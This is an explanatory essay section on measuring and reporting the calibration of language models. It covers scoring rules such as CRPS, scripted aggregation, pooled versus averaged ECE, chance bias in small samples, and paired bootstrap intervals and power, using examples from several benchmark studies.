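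In the example, the conclusion doesn't follow from the reasoning before it, but a list of the worst forecasts can't establish that the agent is underconfident. Events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 25% still happen a quarter of the time, and those cases would appear on such a list. One of FutureSearch's own examples suggests overconfidence instead. The agent gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would fall by at least 8%, and it fell by only about 5%. Measuring the agent's calibration would require all its forecasts, including the good ones.

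## From raw outputs to a published statistic: scripts, averages and sample size

Model rankings computed from benchmark answers can be uncertain, as a small benchmark from July 2026 shows. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) asked six models how many species belong to various bird groups. Four models came from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and two from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini). Each model answered 54 questions in separate sessions, giving a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimate for each. If a model is well calibrated, the true number falls between its 10th and 90th percentile estimates 80% of the time.

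Taxonomists regularly split and merge bird species, so a model should know the numbers roughly but not be certain of them. A genus cannot contain more species than its family, so some answers can also be checked against each other without an answer key. Only two pairs of answers broke this rule, both from Haiku. The benchmark was the third round of a weekly project. The first round tested forecasts against outcomes, and the second tested whether models widened their ranges as questions became more specific.

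Opus 4.8 had the best overall score and did best on groups whose classification is in dispute, while Sonnet 5 did best on the undisputed ones. But DanRKAlex estimated that distinguishing Sonnet 4.6's score from Opus's would take about 1,000 questions, and distinguishing Sonnet 5's from Opus's would take over 3,000.

### A score for a range of numbers

The benchmark's score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it as

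$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbb{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where $y$ is the true number and $F(x)$ is the probability the forecaster gives to the number being at most $x$. The term inside the integral is a Brier score for one yes-or-no question, such as whether a genus has at most 40 species. CRPS adds up these scores over every possible cutoff. Lower is better, and for a forecaster who names a single number with certainty, CRPS is simply the distance from the truth.

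Three percentiles don't determine the whole curve $F$, so an evaluator has to assume a shape for it or use an approximation. Bracher and colleagues describe one, the weighted interval score. For a median $m$ and an 80% range from $l$ to $u$, it becomes

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{1.5}\left(\frac{|y-m|}{2}+\frac{u-l}{10}+d\right),$$

where $d$ is the distance from the true number to the range, or zero if the number lies inside it. Suppose one model estimates 40, 50 and 60 species and another 49, 50 and 51. If the truth is 50, they score 1.3 and 0.1, so the second model gains from its narrow range. If the truth is 44, they score 3.3 and 5.5, although their medians are equally wrong.

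Like the Brier score, CRPS combines calibration and knowledge in one number. It is also measured in species, so large groups have more influence on the average. An estimate that is 5% too high for an order of 6,000 species can add 300 to the score, while an estimate that is double the true size of a genus of 50 species adds at most 50. Bracher and colleagues warn of a similar problem in epidemic forecasting, where long-range forecasts can dominate the average, and suggest looking at each forecast range separately.

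### What a script needs

Scripted aggregation means computing every reported statistic with saved code from saved raw outputs, not by hand or by asking a model to add up. The raw outputs matter most, because researchers need them to apply a new scoring rule later. Karmakar and Chatterjee could repair their letter-scoring fault only because they had kept the models' full replies, and they advise others to do the same. DanRKAlex also used saved logs to check a suspicious pattern, in which weaker models gave a genus and its family the same size. The models' written reasoning confirmed that the pattern was not a coincidence. Saved replies can also be used for new comparisons. Müller and colleagues, for example, applied four confidence methods to the same responses.

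One script should then produce every published table from those outputs. It needs fixed rules for handling refusals, unreadable replies and small groups, and a record of the software and data versions. Karmakar and Chatterjee list their versions, including the Python version, and give the random seed used to select the questions.

There seems to be no documented case of a wrong calibration figure being traced to hand arithmetic or to a model asked to total the results. The nearest evidence is a correction to the paper that describes the weighted interval score. *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) changed two example scores, from 103.9 to 105.3 and from 87.8 to 88.9, and redrew lines in two figures. It also added a missing link to the code. It doesn't give the cause of the errors, and the better of the two example forecasts still scored better after the changes.

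Simple arithmetic can expose some errors even without the code. With 54 questions, an accuracy of 71% is impossible, because 38 right answers make 70.4% and 39 make 72.2%. ECE also cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and some figures in the small-model audit conflict with this rule. The main table lists a token ECE of 0.125 for Mistral on MMLU-Pro. According to an appendix, Mistral's stated confidence was on average 0.707 above its accuracy and 0.490 above its token confidence. Its token confidence was therefore 0.217 above its accuracy on average, so the token ECE for those answers must be at least 0.217.

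The two tables therefore can't describe the same answers. Perhaps the main table averages the token ECE over a different set of prompts. At 0.217, Mistral would have the third-lowest token ECE of the five models instead of the second-lowest. Generating both tables with one script and one list of included prompts would have prevented the conflict, or at least made its cause easy to find.

### Frozen inputs

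In *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, Cao (2026) controlled these steps more thoroughly than most evaluators do. Cao studied a program that observes a coding agent (a language model working through a software task) and predicts from the first steps whether the run will succeed, so that an evaluator can stop the run early and save money. The confidence is the predictor's, not the language model's, but the same record keeping would work for either.

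Cao used 4,989 public runs by ten models on 500 tasks. Before each stage of the analysis, the code compared the hashes of its input files with those recorded at the previous stage. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so comparing hashes shows whether a file has changed. Before testing other confidence thresholds for stopping a run, a later stage had to reproduce all 44,901 earlier decisions at the original threshold. The largest difference in any score was about $10^{-16}$, which is rounding error.

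Cao included a model in the main tests only if it had at least 20 stopping decisions of one kind, and recorded missing results as missing. On a second benchmark, the predictor's confidence never rose high enough to stop a GPT-5 mini run as a success, so that group was empty. Code that returned a calibration error of 0 for an empty group would have wrongly reported perfect calibration.

Excluding runs can change a result a great deal. Cao's predictor stopped 357 runs that it predicted would fail, and its average confidence was 0.106 higher than the share that actually failed. Of those runs, 25 came from Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded at every task in the data, so all 25 predictions were wrong. Leaving them out lowers the gap to about 0.042. Cao published the gap for all 357 runs but excluded Gemini 3 Pro from the tests, because a model that never fails gives no information about how well failures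 are predicted.

Matching hashes and decisions show that the calculation is repeatable, but a repeatable calculation can still be wrong. For example, the program that scores Humanity's Last Exam very probably leaves out the most confident group of answers on every run.

### Pooled and averaged results

The evaluator, not the script, also has to choose the statistic that fits the question. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question in two equally large datasets, and is right 90% of the time on the first and 50% on the second. Its ECE is 0.20 on each dataset, so the average is also 0.20. If the evaluator pools the answers first, confidence and accuracy are both 70%, and the ECE is zero.

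Pooling lets overconfidence on one dataset cancel underconfidence on the other. If every calculation uses the same confidence groups, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the size-weighted average of the separate ECEs. Pooling can therefore change which model ranks higher. A second model that states 80% on every question and is right 70% of the time on both datasets has an ECE of 0.10 either way. It ranks above the first model if the evaluator averages, but below it if the evaluator pools.

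AUROC can move in the other direction. Suppose a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy on each of two datasets, at 90% for every question in the first and 50% for every question in the second. Its confidence doesn't separate right from wrong answers within either dataset, so both AUROCs are 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.74, because the model's confidence is higher on the easier dataset. Whether that should count in the model's favor depends on the use, since it helps a company that sends the model a mixture of questions but not someone who asks about only one subject.

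Brier scores and CRPS avoid this particular choice because each answer has its own score, so pooling all the answers gives the same result as averaging the datasets' scores weighted by dataset size.

In the bird benchmark, GPT-4o ranked as the best calibrated of the six models by overall ECE. DanRKAlex rejects that ranking because GPT-4o's confidence hardly varied and happened to match its overall accuracy. Sonnet 4.6 used more distinct confidence values than Sonnet 5 but was worse calibrated, so more varied confidence does not guarantee better calibration.

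A pooled figure can hide a large error on one model, as it did for Cao's predictor. When the predictor stopped runs as successes, its average confidence was 0.019 too high over 2,465 decisions. The gap was 0.186 for GPT-5 mini, which accounted for 235 of those decisions, and about 0.002 for the other nine models combined.

Positive and negative changes can also cancel out in an average. In Kim and Kang's experiment, changing the context moved the ECE gap within a setting by 0.287 on average, but the average gap over all 20 settings stayed almost the same.

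Even a simple percentage can depend on the order of the steps. Karmakar and Chatterjee measured how much of the accuracy lost to their scoring fault came back when they searched the text for answer phrases:

| Model | Accuracy lost | Accuracy recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.653 | 0.614 | 94.0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.662 | 0.668 | 100.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.507 | 0.560 | 110.5% |
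| Mistral-7B | 0.655 | 0.620 | 94.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.793 | 0.606 | 76.4% |
| Average | 0.654 | 0.614 | |

Dividing the average recovery by the average loss gives 93.8%, the figure in the paper, while averaging the five rates gives 95.3%. The first figure is lower because it gives more weight to models that lost more accuracy, and Qwen lost the most and recovered the smallest share. The difference is harmless here, but a reader would need to know the method to reproduce 93.8%.

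### Calibration error from chance alone

Even a perfectly calibrated model almost never has a measured ECE of zero. If it gives ten answers with 75% confidence, it can't get exactly 7.5 right, and quite often it will get six or nine. ECE uses the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy, so groups with accuracy above or below their confidence both add to the error.

For a group of $n_m$ answers with true accuracy $p_m$, the average gap from chance alone is about

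$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}}.$$

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers, spread evenly over ten confidence groups from 0 to 1, its ECE will average about 0.10 by chance. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst models in Dai and Wang's comparison of confidence scales. The chance error rises to about 0.14 with 54 answers and falls to about 0.045 with 500. Dividing the 100 answers into twenty groups instead of ten also raises it to about 0.14.

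The bias also depends on how a model distributes its confidence. If a perfectly calibrated model gives all 100 answers 90% confidence, they all fall into one group, and chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.02. A model that always states 90% but is right only 85% of the time would have a measured ECE of about 0.05 on average, so it would usually score better than the perfectly calibrated model with varied confidence, whose ECE is about 0.10. This gives models like GPT-4o in the bird benchmark a second advantage when the number of questions is small.

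Small samples affect large calibration errors much less. If a group's true gap is 40 points and chance moves the measured gap a few points up or down, these chance deviations cancel on average. Small samples are therefore a poor explanation for the very high verbalized ECEs on hard exams, but they could easily account for a difference between 0.03 and 0.05.

An evaluator can estimate how much ECE chance alone would produce for any set of confidence values. A script randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using its confidence value as the probability that it is right, then computes the ECE. It repeats this many times and averages the results. This average estimates the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidence values. Publishing it next to the measured ECE would show how much of the measured ECE is beyond what chance would produce.

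### Intervals for the difference between two models

Two models that answer the same questions share much of their sampling error, because an easy set of questions helps both. A paired bootstrap accounts for this. For a test with 500 questions, a script draws 500 of them at random, allowing repeats, and takes both models' answers to each question drawn. It computes the statistic for each model and subtracts one from the other. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the models.

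Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions. Their Brier scores on single questions each have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between the two models' scores is 0.8. The 95% interval for the difference in their average scores extends about 0.017 either way if the evaluator pairs the scores by question, and about 0.037 otherwise. The interval around a difference of 0.02 would therefore exclude zero only if the scores were paired.

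Karmakar and Chatterjee used this method to test the effect of moving the instruction in the prompt. Accuracy fell in all ten model-dataset combinations that involved classifying single texts, and the interval for the drop excluded zero each time. The largest drop was 0.471 (interval 0.422 to 0.519), for Llama on news topics, and the smallest was 0.061 (0.034 to 0.088), for Phi on film reviews. Kim and Kang found that the interval for the effect of context excluded zero in 19 of 20 settings when measured by ECE and in 17 when measured by AUROC. Random variation in which questions were sampled therefore can't explain either effect.

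An interval for a single ECE requires more care because resampling adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data. The perfectly calibrated model with a measured ECE of 0.10 would average about 0.14 across the resamples, and the interval would exclude zero even though the true ECE is zero. Much of this bias cancels in a comparison of two models with similar confidence distributions.

Resampling must also keep related answers together. Cao tested each model with up to nine versions of the predictor, each trained on a different selection of the other models' runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, confidence in failure was too high in all eight of the versions that made enough predictions. The eight versions judged the same set of runs, so their results are not independent, and each version stopped only 32 to 40 of those runs as failures. Cao therefore resampled whole tasks. The typical gap was 0.111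 after an adjustment for the model's success rate, with an interval of 0.051 to 0.149. On the second benchmark, the gap was 0.062, with an interval of −0.109 to 0.256, so the test neither confirmed nor ruled out the same problem.

Small tests can produce large differences by chance. *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* tested a forecasting system on 24 past events. Splitting each forecast into branches of possible developments lowered the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214. That drop is about four times the yearly improvement of ForecastBench's leading models, but the paired bootstrap interval for the difference included zero. A simpler test that only counted which version did better on each event gave a p-value of 0.064, which corresponds to 17 wins out of 24 if there were no ties. The paper presents the scores as descriptive and notes that it explored several comparisons, which raises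 the chance of finding one good result by luck.

Power is the chance that a test will detect a difference that really exists. For a true average difference $\delta$ between two models' scores, and a standard deviation $\sigma$ of that difference across questions, the number of questions needed for 80% power at the usual 5% significance level is about

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

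Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. If DanRKAlex's estimates assume 80% power, a test with 54 questions had about a 10% chance of showing a significant difference between Sonnet 4.6 and Opus, and about a 7% chance between Sonnet 5 and Opus. Two equally good models would show a significant difference 5% of the time. For 54 questions to give 80% power, the difference would need to be about four times as large for the first pair and seven times as large for the second.

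The figure of 3,000 questions is uncertain because DanRKAlex calculated it after seeing the results, from a difference that 54 questions can't measure well. If the true difference between Sonnet 5 and Opus is twice the observed one, about 750 questions would be enough, but if it is half the observed one, the benchmark would need 12,000.
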